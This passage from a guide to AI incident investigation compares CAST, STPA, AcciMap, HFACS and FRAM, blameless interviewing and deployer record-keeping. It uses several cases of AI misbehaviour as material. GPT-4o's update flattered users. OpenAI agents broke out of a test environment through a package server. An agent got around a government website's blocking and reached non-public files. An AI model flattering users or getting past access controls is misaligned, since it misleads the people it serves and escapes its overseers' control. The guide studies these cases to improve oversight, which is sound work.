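Every link is consistent with the published record, and the chain leads to a good remedy, isolating or replacing the server. But the chain leaves out the warning in May, the advice on 27 June and the restart.

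The team would have done better to ask first why the tests were running on 11 July. The answers could have led through the restart to the leaders' incomplete picture, and then to the information that never reached them. So five whys can reach an organisational cause, provided somebody already suspects one. CAST requires the investigator to examine the responders and the leaders whether or not anyone suspects them. It also keeps the technical finding, since the server is one of the controllers.

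### What an investigator needs

CAST depends on asking people why they did things. The official report on Moerdijk does not explain the decision not to have the control system help operators during a restart, so Leveson had to guess at some of the reasons behind the management failings. The analysis of OpenAI has the same weakness, and it gets worse higher up the structure. The agents left more than a thousand transcripts, but there is almost no public record of what the managers were thinking.

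Investigators also need the authority to examine everyone in the diagram. METR could not have completed a CAST analysis, because its terms left out how OpenAI responded. An employee who reports to the head of security would have to examine their own boss, who is one of the controllers. A mandate from the board would make it easier to question people at that level.

A CAST analysis takes time and training. Researchers interviewed fifty people to model the control structure for one study of how American laboratories exchange data, according to MIT. A single company should need fewer interviews, since that study covered a whole national system. Leveson complains that published comparisons often match experts in an older method against beginners in hers, who then do the analysis badly. That would conveniently explain any poor result, but it also suggests that a company risks a bad analysis if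 it gives the job to an untrained engineer.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to CAST is the labour it takes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA, a sister method for finding hazards before an accident. Finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a good result for the effort, but the estimate is Google's own, was made with hindsight, and concerns the reliability of a service. The paper responds that analysts can start with the worst potential losses and do the rest later. A company could similarly save CAST for a few serious or puzzling incidents.

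CAST also depends heavily on the analyst's diagram, because an investigator won't examine a controller that isn't in it. Walsh and Schulker drew their boundary around the healthcare system and included no regulator, so none of their four recommendations is addressed to one. The analysis of OpenAI puts everyone who designs and runs tests into one box. An analyst who split that box by team might ask whether one team had failed to warn another.

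A defender of CAST could reply that every method depends on such choices, and that a diagram at least lets other people see them and object. That is true, but the defence would be more convincing if separate teams had analysed the same AI incident and reached similar findings. Neither the Carnegie Mellon study nor Leveson's paper reports such a test.

More fundamentally, the method may not suit trained systems at all. Engineers can check a pressure valve against a written specification of what it should do, but nobody specifies a language model's behaviour in that way, and further training can change that behaviour.

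Researchers have started to answer this. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that STPA's steps apply to AI systems with a few adaptations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same approach to look for causes of losing control of an AI system. CAST has also always had to deal with people, who are controllers that nobody specified. And staff can specify what an environment must prevent even when they can't specify the model inside it.

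These replies are fairly persuasive about the organisation around a model but weaker about the model itself. An investigator can ask a responder what she thought was happening and usually get a useful, if fallible, answer, but METR had to analyse transcripts on a huge scale to find out what the agents expected of the scorer. CAST can identify training as a controller that rewarded the wrong behaviour, but only experiments like those in the previous section can test whether that reward produced the behaviour in July.

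### Preparing with STPA

A company can do much of the work before anything goes wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson introduces in the *STPA Handbook*, also builds on STAMP. It has four steps:

1. Identify the losses and hazards.
2. Model the control structure.
3. List the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

A controller can act unsafely by giving a command it shouldn't, failing to give one that is needed, giving one at the wrong time, or stopping one too soon. In the OpenAI case, the missing order to stop on 27 June would be a failure to give a needed command, and the restart on 7 July would be a command given too early.

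An investigator who has an STPA from before the incident already has a draft of the first two parts of CAST and can compare the events with the STPA's scenarios. If the analysts had foreseen what happened, the investigator needs to find out why nobody acted on the warning. If they hadn't, the STPA needs correcting, and other scenarios may be missing for the same reason.

An STPA can also help a company notice trouble before any harm occurs. Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a hazard analysis, because many accidents follow a change that makes one of them false. If OpenAI had written down the assumption that agents could not pass messages through the package server, the note of 12 May would have contradicted it two months before the break-in. That assumption is much easier to pick out now than it would have been in April.

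Even a thorough analysis can miss a serious hazard. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team listed 436 actions but missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Investigators who reuse an existing analysis can also inherit its mistakes. At Moerdijk, the hazard analysts and the operators both believed that the catalyst was harmless. An investigator who starts from an old control structure should therefore check it against what people were doing and what they knew at the time of the incident.

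## AcciMap, HFACS and FRAM, and how to choose among the methods

A CAST analysis takes a lot of work and depends on interviews with managers, so it won't suit every incident. Three other methods also cover causes beyond the last error before the harm. Analysts use AcciMap to chart how decisions at several levels, from government down to equipment, led to an accident. HFACS gives them a fixed list of categories for human and organisational failures. They use FRAM to describe how people normally do the work and how ordinary variations in it can combine to cause harm.

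### How to draw an AcciMap

Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. The usual chart has six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, company management, technical and operational management, the activities of people and machines, and equipment and surroundings. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, drew one for a train derailment, working from the official report. The procedure goes roughly like this:

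1. Name the critical event, the moment at which people lost control of the hazard.
2. Go through the record and mark each relevant decision, action, consequence and condition.
3. Put each one at its level on the chart.
4. Draw an arrow from each entry to whatever it influenced.

An arrow in an AcciMap means only that one thing influenced another. Unlike a gate in a fault tree, it doesn't show whether the harm required that cause. This makes AcciMap easier to apply to management decisions, which rarely have all-or-nothing effects, but it also makes it easy to draw an arrow on weak evidence. Analysts can use dashed arrows for doubtful influences.

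### An AcciMap of the GPT-4o sycophancy incident

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

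OpenAI published two postmortems. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. It doesn't describe the tests before launch or the decision to go ahead. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, covers both. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. An AcciMap drawn from the first account alone would have had almost nothing at the management levels.

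The map below is based on both accounts, but OpenAI did not draw or endorse it. A question mark shows a link that OpenAI only suspects, or that the accounts imply but don't state. X is the critical event, in which ChatGPT gives sycophantic answers to the public.

| Level | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Nothing in either account | |
| Regulators and associations | Nothing in either account | |
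| Company management | A. Safety tests can block a launch, but OpenAI reviews general behaviour less formally | C?, F? |
| | B. Personal advice is not yet a primary focus | C? |
| Technical and operational management | C. Offline tests look good, but none of the launch tests tracks sycophancy | F |
| | D. Staff add a reward for good user ratings and combine it with other changes | G? |
| | E. The user trial measures ratings, preferences and usage | I |
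| | F. OpenAI decides to launch | X |
| Activities of people and machines | G. Training weakens the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | I?, X? |
| | H. Some expert testers feel that the model is slightly off | F (overruled) |
| | I. Trial users seem to like the model | F |
| Equipment and surroundings | J. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers | G?, I? |
| | K. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases | X? |

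The most useful link on the map is from entry J to both the training and the user trial. The new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, training would have made the model more agreeable, and users in the trial would have rated it highly for the same reason. The favourable trial result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. This is a common-cause failure, like the missing label that made two safeguards fail in the fault-tree example.

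Expert testing was the check that depended least on ratings, but the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh a vague sense of unease against good results on everything it had measured. It launched the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The map's top two levels are empty, which could mean that governments and regulators had no influence or that nobody considered them. An investigator with access would ask whether any outside rule applied to the launch and what determined its date. The accounts don't identify who made the decision, so entry F might belong one level higher.

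An AcciMap can't confirm the links in the training, which OpenAI described as an early assessment. Testing them would take retraining.

### HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation, building on Reason's Swiss cheese model. The analyst sorts each failure into one of four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Each level has narrower categories, such as errors and rule violations under unsafe acts.

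In the GPT-4o case, an analyst might classify the launch under decision errors and the missing sycophancy test under organisational processes. The training fits these categories badly because, if a combination of training changes was the cause, any one person involved may not have done anything unsafe. The analyst would then have to force this cause into a category or leave it out.

The term "unsafe act" also invites blame before anyone has asked why the act made sense to the person who did it. Underwood and Waterson report that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) chose neutral wording for this reason in its own method, which is derived from the Swiss cheese model.

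Fixed categories are most useful when a company has many incidents to compare. If staff file every incident under the same headings, the company can count how often someone overruled a tester's warning and see whether the number falls after a change in the rules. The categories have to suit the field. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing list for AI called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Analysts use it to record a system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". A company would still have to add categories for decisions, supervision and monitoring.

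### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from work that usually goes well. The analyst lists the functions, which are the things people or machines do, and describes six aspects of each: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time.

At the café, one function is to answer a customer's question about nuts. The question is the input and the answer is the output. A precondition is that the cake already has a label. The assistant's resources include the label and the kitchen staff. The shop's allergy rules are the control, and the queue limits the time.

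Next, the analyst asks how each function varies from day to day and how that affects the others. When the shop is busy, the assistant relies on the label instead of asking the kitchen. This keeps the queue moving and is normally harmless. It led to harm only when it coincided with a change of baker. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, in which small variations, each tolerable, reinforce one another.

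For the GPT-4o incident, an analyst using FRAM would begin with how OpenAI normally releases an update, comparing this release with the five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness that the company had made since May 2024. The analyst would ask how often expert testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine, how staff usually weighed that unease against good scores, and whether the user trials varied in size or length. OpenAI says that it often tests small training changes separately and then combines them, so the analyst would also ask what made this combination different. The analyst would study what worked too, since staff recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release. OpenAI answered almost none of these questions in its postmortems. If testers had often raised vague concerns that came to nothing, overruling them would look much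 more reasonable than it does on the AcciMap.

To answer such questions, an analyst needs staff who will describe the shortcuts they actually take as well as the official procedure. An analyst who has only published documents will probably diagram just the official procedure.

### Studies that applied several methods to one accident

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to a disaster in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand, where six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk. The three methods produced significantly different results. The researchers recommended keeping AcciMap's chart and arrows but adding the main strength of HFACS, a list of failure types, adapted to the field.

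Underwood and Waterson compared AcciMap, CAST and the ATSB's method by applying them to the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in northern England, which killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 people. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, after the bars holding these rails in position failed. Five days earlier, a local manager had forgotten an inspection that should have caught the damage. He had combined it with another inspection because staff and track access were limited.

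With all three methods, the analysts could trace the derailment from the broken bars up to the way the rail company managed maintenance. The methods differed in what they made the analyst write down:

| Method | What the analysis made clear | What it left out or obscured |
|---|---|---|
| ATSB method | How local conditions, such as limited time for inspections, affected individual actions | Why the organisational problems existed, and what feedback managers lacked |
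| AcciMap | How management decisions affected work on the track, on one page | Who controlled whom, and what feedback managers lacked |
| CAST | Responsibilities, feedback and the reasons for each unsafe decision | A simple overall picture, because the findings took several documents |

The missing feedback mattered at Grayrigg, where nobody at a review meeting the day after the missed inspection noticed the omission, and staff recorded the inspection as complete. CAST requires the analyst to ask what managers would believe from such a record, whereas an AcciMap has no set place for that question.

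CAST took about twice as long as either of the other methods. Underwood and Waterson think AcciMap would have taken about as long as CAST if they had added two companion charts, an ActorMap of the people and organisations involved at each level and an InfoFlowMap of how they communicated. These comparisons cover only the time spent analysing a finished report, so a real investigation would also need time for interviews and technical tests.

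The official report limited what any method could find. It did not cover national government, so the top of the AcciMap stayed empty, and it contained too little history for the CAST analysis to establish whether changes at the company had gradually increased the risk. One researcher did the CAST and ATSB analyses and the other did the AcciMap, so some of the differences between the results may come from the researchers rather than the methods.

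Still, Underwood and Waterson concluded that the method based on the Swiss cheese model could support a systems analysis if the investigator already thought in systems terms. They suggested it for working investigators, who are short of time, and CAST for researchers.

The comparison of methods that comes closest to an AI incident is *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, in which Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analyzed a March 2018 crash where an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They applied eight methods, including fault trees, HFACS, FRAM, AcciMap and CAST. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap did best overall, and they recommended using it with an ActorMap.

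That ranking deserves some caution because two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and the researchers rated the practical criteria from their own experience. The 2026 review by Sidhu and colleagues cites no study that compares methods on an incident involving a language model or an agent. Until someone does such a study, the evidence for using any method on these incidents comes mostly from railways, roads and outdoor recreation.

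### Finding what the method looks for

In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes that investigators found reflected those assumptions. The three researchers called this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Those causes then tended to become the list of things to fix. Hollnagel has a rival method to promote, and a study of manuals is only indirect evidence of what investigators do, but later work suggests the same.

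*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) summarises a study of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. Four independent analyses used AcciMap or CAST, and the causes found with the two methods overlapped by as little as 8 per cent. Differences in wording or detail may explain part of this, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

Analysts may find few contributing factors at the upper levels even when their method covers them. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of studies using AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP and FRAM, found more contributing factors at the lower levels, such as equipment, staff and operating processes. Accidents may have more causes at those levels, but investigators also usually have the best records there, as in the Hugging Face case.

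### How far analysts agree

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also reports the most detailed experiment on agreement. Thirty safety practitioners and researchers learned AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links causes to tasks. They spent an hour applying each method to the Uber crash, then did it again four weeks later. The organisers supplied the contributing factors, so the analysts only had to place and connect them or classify them.

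The researchers compared the answers of every pair among ten of the analysts. The typical overlap between two analysts was 57 per cent with CAST and 42 per cent with AcciMap. They regarded anything above 80 per cent as acceptable.

The AcciMap figure covers two tasks on which agreement differed widely. Analysts typically agreed on a factor's level 57 per cent of the time, but the arrows they drew overlapped by only 27 per cent. Even an analyst who repeated the task a month later reproduced only about 36 per cent of their own arrows. This is a serious problem for AcciMap, because without the arrows it is just a list of causes sorted by level.

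CAST's advantage may come partly from how the exercise was set up. The analysts received 17 factors and a finished control structure for CAST, whereas for AcciMap they received 37 factors and had to decide which of the 666 possible pairs to connect. In a real investigation, CAST analysts also have to draw the control structure, and two analysts may draw it differently. Most participants were also new to the methods, and experienced analysts might agree more often. The Sewol study also favoured CAST, though, with 65 per cent overlap between analysts against 38 per cent for AcciMap.

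Agreement between analysts also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since they can make the same mistake. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared trained practitioners' analyses with those of experts in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* They found a weak to moderate correlation for all three methods and called for more research before people rely on the methods with confidence. Nobody knows how well the experts' own analyses matched the true causes.

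Investigators should therefore treat each arrow as a hypothesis until a record supports it. As a precaution, two people can draw the chart separately and then check their disagreements against the evidence. Merging the two charts without this check would keep the false arrows along with the true ones.

### Choosing and combining methods

Three combinations have reasonable support from these studies:

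- AcciMap with an ActorMap and an InfoFlowMap, when it matters who was involved and what they told one another. Underwood and Waterson expect this to remove most of AcciMap's advantage in speed.
- AcciMap with a fixed list of failure types, when a company wants to compare incidents. Stanton and colleagues note that researchers have already made such lists for lorry crashes and outdoor recreation.
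- CAST for the analysis and an AcciMap for the summary, when readers outside the investigation need to understand the result. Nobody seems to have tested this pairing, but it follows from the strengths of each method at Grayrigg.

For AI incidents, any of these may also need tests on the model.

The table below can help an investigator choose a method based on what they have available. The times are rough estimates for a small team, because the studies give few figures. An investigator who sees the warning sign in the last column should change methods or collect more evidence before recommending anything.

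| Kind of incident | Evidence available | Time | Access to management | Recommended method | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple fault that staff can reproduce | Logs and a working test setup | Hours to days | Not needed | Five whys, with a check on each link | The fault returns after the fix, or a "why" has two good answers |
| Several safeguards fail together | Records from each safeguard | Days | Little | Fault tree | The important branches end in people's judgement |
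| A model does something nobody intended | Transcripts, the same model version and, ideally, training records | Days to months | Enough to get access to the model | Replays and counterfactual runs, with a fault tree for the safeguards | The effect disappears in fresh runs, or staff had seen warnings |
| Decisions by several teams contribute, and outsiders investigate | Published accounts and official reports | Days | None | AcciMap with an ActorMap | The management levels are nearly empty, or two analysts draw very different arrows |
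| Serious harm follows missed warnings | Logs, staff messages and interviews | Weeks to months | Full, with authority to question leaders | CAST, with an AcciMap as the summary | Guesses fill the space for why each decision made sense |
| Many minor incidents may share causes | Short reports in a common format | Weeks to set up, then minutes for each report | Little | An HFACS-style list adapted to AI | "Other" becomes a large category, or two people file the same report differently |
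| Routine work leads to harm, and no part clearly failed | Observation of normal work and candid interviews | Weeks | Cooperation from managers and staff | FRAM | The diagram matches the written procedure exactly |

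## Interviewing people without assigning blame

Several of these methods depend on people describing what they really did, including shortcuts and mistakes that could get them into trouble. A log can show that an engineer closed an alert, but only the engineer can explain what she thought it meant. If she expects her answer to end up in her personnel file, she will probably keep it short and guarded.

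### How blame hides causes

John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, described this problem as a cycle in a 2012 essay, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, now on Kitchen Soap. Managers punish an engineer whose action contributed to a failure. Other engineers then trust managers less and stop volunteering details. As a result, managers know less about how people do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and errors become more likely.

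Blaming someone also ends the search for causes too early. Allspaw borrows a distinction from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a "first story", human error is the cause of a failure, and in a "second story" it is the effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. Suppose the engineer's alert concerned an agent that later did harm. In the first story, she was careless and needs retraining. In the second, she had closed thirty harmless alerts of the same kind that week, and nothing on her screen showed that another team had already reported the agent. The company can fix these problems, which would remain even if she left.

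### From aviation to software

Aviation regulators have long accepted that people report more mistakes when fewer are punished. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use them for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

In health care, this approach is usually called "just culture". According to *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations*, reformers such as Lucian Leape, Albert Wu and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argue that punishment hinders learning and that hospitals should try to repair the harm instead. Under a definition quoted in Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018), staff aren't blamed for system failings they can't control, but they can be blamed for consciously disregarding a clear risk or falsifying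 a record.

Allspaw drew on Dekker's work when he described Etsy's "blameless postmortems". His essay contained no practical advice, so Etsy (2016) published a guide for the people who lead them. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a similar practice. At one company meeting, an engineer explained how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed the release at once, and colleagues gave him two bonuses for how he handled the incident.

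Google writes its postmortems on the assumption that everyone involved had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had". The second assumption is stronger than an investigator needs. An investigator need only assume that an action made sense to the person at the time, and can still record that it was a bad decision.

### How to run the interviews

The interviewer should understand the system but have no authority over the interviewee, and should have played no part in the decisions under investigation. No one from human resources should sit in on the interview, and the investigators shouldn't pass their notes to anyone who decides on discipline.

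An interviewer usually can't promise that nobody will face discipline, because somebody else makes that decision. An executive who has the authority should make the promise in writing before the first interview. It could say that the company will not use interview statements in disciplinary cases, pay decisions or performance reviews, apart from listed exceptions. Interviewees also need to know that the promise doesn't bind a court or a regulator, particularly if lawyers control the interviews and records.

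According to Allspaw, a good account covers what the person did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. It helps to let people give this account once from memory before showing them the logs, which contain things they didn't know at the time.

| Question that invites a defence | Question that invites an account |
|---|---|
| Why didn't you stop the run? | What did the alert look like to you, and what did you expect to happen next? |
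| Didn't you realise the agent had internet access? | What did you believe the agent could reach, and how did you know? |
| Why did you ignore the procedure? | How do people here usually handle an alert like this? |
| Who is to blame for the restart? | What would have made you delay the restart, and who could have told you? |

The answers often fall into one of three groups that Allspaw takes from Hollnagel. People thought the accident was impossible, thought it had nothing to do with what they were doing, or thought the likely benefit was worth the risk. For the on-call staff who let the OpenAI test continue on 27 June, the remedy would depend on the answer. Someone who thought a breakout was impossible needed better information about the environment, while someone who thought the risk was worth taking may have been under pressure to finish.

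Finally, the people involved should read the draft. At Google, senior engineers first check whether the writers have kept the important data, described the full impact and looked deeply enough for causes. The company adds the document to its collection once those involved are satisfied with it. For a serious incident, this probably gives the people involved too much control, because a manager could block a finding. Interviewees should be able to correct facts and attach an objection, but the investigators should decide the conclusions.

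### Rewriting a blaming finding

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly refused to use sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

A non-blaming version would use the same facts: "An employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt, thinking it would help. Nobody else at the company confirmed the change before it took effect, and xAI reversed it after users pointed it out." Besides being more polite, this version leads readers to ask how one person could change what Grok told the public, what checks xAI had, and why users noticed before staff did. Investigators could even use the remark about culture to ask what xAI told new employees about changing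 prompts.

Those questions became pressing three months later, when another unauthorised change to the prompt caused the "white genocide" incident described earlier. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised additional checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as quoted by Newsday. Those checks address the question the February explanation left open. But blaming the employee in February may not have caused the second incident, because xAI may have added a check then that someone later got around.

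### Promises the organisation can keep

A broken promise is probably worse than none, because the next interviewee will have heard about it. A reader commenting on Lean Blog describes an organisation that calls employees in for a disciplinary inquiry once two or more risk reports name them, even though the reports are meant to encourage people to speak up. This is only an anonymous anecdote, but employees there would soon learn to keep their names out of reports.

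Health workers hold back reports out of fear, but also because they don't believe that reporting will change anything, as *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* notes. Telling interviewees later what their evidence led to takes little effort and may do as much good as the original promise.

As with CAST, the inquiry has to cover managers. Otherwise the report will contain only engineers' decisions, even if it describes them kindly. Managers can also use their position to narrow an inquiry. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety employee repeats an allegation that the company pressed staff to limit the investigation of another incident. OpenAI disputes the allegation. Staff need a way to report any such pressure to someone above the managers concerned, such as a board committee.

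The organisation also needs a separate process for handling recklessness and concealment, and staff should know in advance which acts it covers. For an AI developer, these might include deleting logs after an incident, lying to investigators, and knowingly switching off a required safeguard without approval. In a common check called the substitution test, investigators consider whether a colleague with the same training and information might have done the same. If most of the team routinely switched off that safeguard to meet deadlines, disciplining one of them would leave the practice in place. If an interview reveals one of these acts, the interviewer should stop and refer the matter, and whoever takes it over should collect the evidence from scratch.

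### Evidence from hospitals

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard measured teamwork in eight hospital units as part of a larger study of medication errors. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illnesses made the link slightly stronger.

Investigators had found some of the errors by asking staff to report them, so Edmondson suspected that the better teams were simply more willing to admit mistakes. To check, another researcher, who had not seen the survey results or error rates, interviewed nurses and spent a couple of days in each unit. He found differences in how openly staff discussed errors, and these fitted her explanation. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, one nurse in a punitive unit said that after a mistake she was treated like a small child being scolded. Managers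 of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson came up with her explanation only after the result surprised her. The study also doesn't show that patients in the open units suffered less harm. But it gives a good reason to distrust raw counts. If an AI developer introduces non-blaming interviews and reported incidents rise, staff may be hiding less rather than making more mistakes.

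The evidence on just culture as a policy is more discouraging. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) combined a survey of hospitals with public quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. Of the 457 hospitals Edwards approached, 270 replied, and 211 of those said they had adopted a just culture. More than half reported a positive effect and 27 per cent saw none, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*.

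Edwards found no association between adopting a just culture and the public quality ratings. In the national survey, only about 45 per cent of staff said that their hospital responded to error without punishment, a modest improvement on 2007 (Physician's Weekly, 2018). Managers answered these questions about 20 per cent more favourably than other staff. Self-reporting was one of the top three sources of cases for review in only 25 hospitals, and hospitals with a just culture were no more likely to be among them. The one encouraging result was somewhat better peer review at the 33 hospitals that reported a strongly positive effect.

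The study is limited because each hospital decided for itself whether it had "adopted" a just culture. Some meant a full programme, while others meant principles that applied only to nurses. The national survey also included hospitals that had never tried it. Lean Blog suggests that many of the 211 hospitals may not really have changed. That is plausible, but the same argument could explain away any disappointing result unless someone specifies beforehand how to recognise a just culture that is working.

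Some reports are more favourable. AHRQ, the US agency that runs the national survey, held a webcast on hospital initiatives that it said had improved staff ratings (*Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results*). According to The ICE Community, a study with a co-author from The Just Culture Company reported improvements in punitive responses of up to 35 per cent in a year. The webcast covered selected successes, and the co-author's company has an interest in the study's result, so neither outweighs Edwards's null results, but they suggest that some hospitals do better than the average.

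Software companies offer even less evidence. Google says that blameless postmortems make its systems more reliable, but it bases this on its own experience rather than a measured comparison. So the case for non-blaming interviews rests mainly on the reasonable idea that people say less when they are afraid. A company that adopts these interviews should survey its staff, rather than its managers, to find out whether staff believe the promise not to blame them.

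### Who is held to account

The main objection is that a method designed to protect nervous engineers also protects executives who cut the safety budget and people who keep making the same mistake. Allspaw answers that engineers are still "on the hook", because they have to explain what happened and help prevent a repeat. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". It may satisfy colleagues who had to deal with an outage, but it is unlikely to satisfy a company after someone else's AI agents broke into its servers.

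Accountability can be decided in a separate process, with its own evidence and rules. Protecting what an engineer says in an interview doesn't protect the logs, contracts and emails that show what the company did. A non-blaming report can also state plainly that management approved a launch after testers had raised concerns, without deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

This works only if the other process exists and the people under scrutiny don't run it. A manager outside the team may be enough to run it for an engineer, but for senior executives it has to be the board, a regulator or a court. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* (October 2026) described new lawsuits, official probes and growing calls to hold AI companies legally responsible, but noted that courts had not fully tested how existing laws apply when intent and knowledge are hard to prove. Until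 they do, critics have some reason to suspect that "blameless" will in practice mean that no senior executive is held responsible.

Repeated mistakes are easier to handle, because investigators can compare people who do the same work. Edmondson describes a radiology department where the chief charted each doctor's missed tumours over a long period. Even experts miss something in 10 to 15 per cent of mammograms, so a miss rate well above that of colleagues is stronger evidence of a problem than a single miss. The doctors could go back to the images they had misread to learn why. If an engineer's error rate stays high after similar help, it is a matter for the manager, not the investigators.

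### "The model went rogue"

AI companies can explain an incident without naming any person, by attributing it to the model. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was gathering public information about spending on medicine. When an Australian government statistics site blocked its requests, the agent kept trying other approaches until it got in, and it also reached non-public files. An OpenAI spokesman said that its "models took actions we did not intend", according to The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026). Like "human error", this explanation is true but incomplete, and it can easily end the inquiry.

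Critics had made the same complaint about the Hugging Face break-in. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the talk of rogue models a convenient framing that absolves the company while making its products look powerful. *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* (In Business Phoenix) rightly says that the phrase hides decisions about design, access and monitoring. But it then attributes the incident to human error, which is no better a place for an investigation to stop.

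An investigator who refuses to discuss the model's behaviour, for fear of excusing the company, would miss a real cause. The Irish Times compares blaming the AI to blaming a bullet for a shooting, but the comparison fails because models differ in behaviour much more than bullets do. In one of Anthropic's replays, a newer Claude model always refused a step that the original usually took. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* also objects to the claim that OpenAI's agents "didn't go rogue" because they were still pursuing the goal that engineers had given them. Haggstrom argues that an AI pursuing its assigned goal by means nobody wanted is close to what a classic thought experiment about AI describes.

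Investigators need to know whether a model's behaviour is a propensity and whether anyone has tested that. Whether to call the model "rogue" is mostly an argument about a word. Calling the behaviour a propensity is a finding if investigators can say when the model behaves this way, how often, and compared with what. Anthropic's diagnoses of its models at least came with experiments of this kind. Identifying a propensity should also lead somebody to do something differently. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found problems with how the model kept to the scope of a task and sought authorisation. That finding was useful to the company, although outsiders would need the test results to judge it.

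Assuming good faith encourages people to speak candidly and counters hindsight bias, but investigators should not extend that assumption to models. A model's transcript gives no similar reason to assume the model meant well, so investigators should treat whether an agent hid what it was doing as an open question until someone has checked.

In the Australian case, investigators could replay the run from the first blocked request and count how often the model looked for another way in, then repeat the test with an instruction to stop when a site refuses access. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in its instructions. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much the gap mattered here. The investigators would then need to interview the people who wrote the instructions,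 gave the agent its access and decided how closely to monitor a routine research task, and ask each what they had expected the agent to do when a website refused access.

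## Investigating as a deployer without access to the model

Many deployers rent a model from a supplier and use it over the internet. When something goes wrong, they can interview their staff, read their logs and send the model new requests. They can find out what went into the model and what came out, how often the current model repeats the error, and whether a different prompt, document or permission would have prevented it. They usually can't find out on their own why the model behaves that way or what the supplier has changed.

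### Who holds which records

| Subject | Records the deployer controls | Records it must request |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Its prompts, users' messages, retrieved documents, results from its tools | Text that the supplier added, and anything its safety filters blocked |
| Model | The model name and settings in each request | The exact version, hidden reasoning, changes to the servers, changes in training |
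| Powers | Permissions, accounts, tool versions | Limits that the supplier's platform imposes |
| People | The user interface, staff procedures, complaints | Similar complaints from other customers |

The deployer has to save its own records as events happen. If a log contains only a link to a policy document and somebody later edits the document, nobody can reconstruct what the model read. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the incident. The user interface matters because the screen can cut off a model's correct answer before an important exception.

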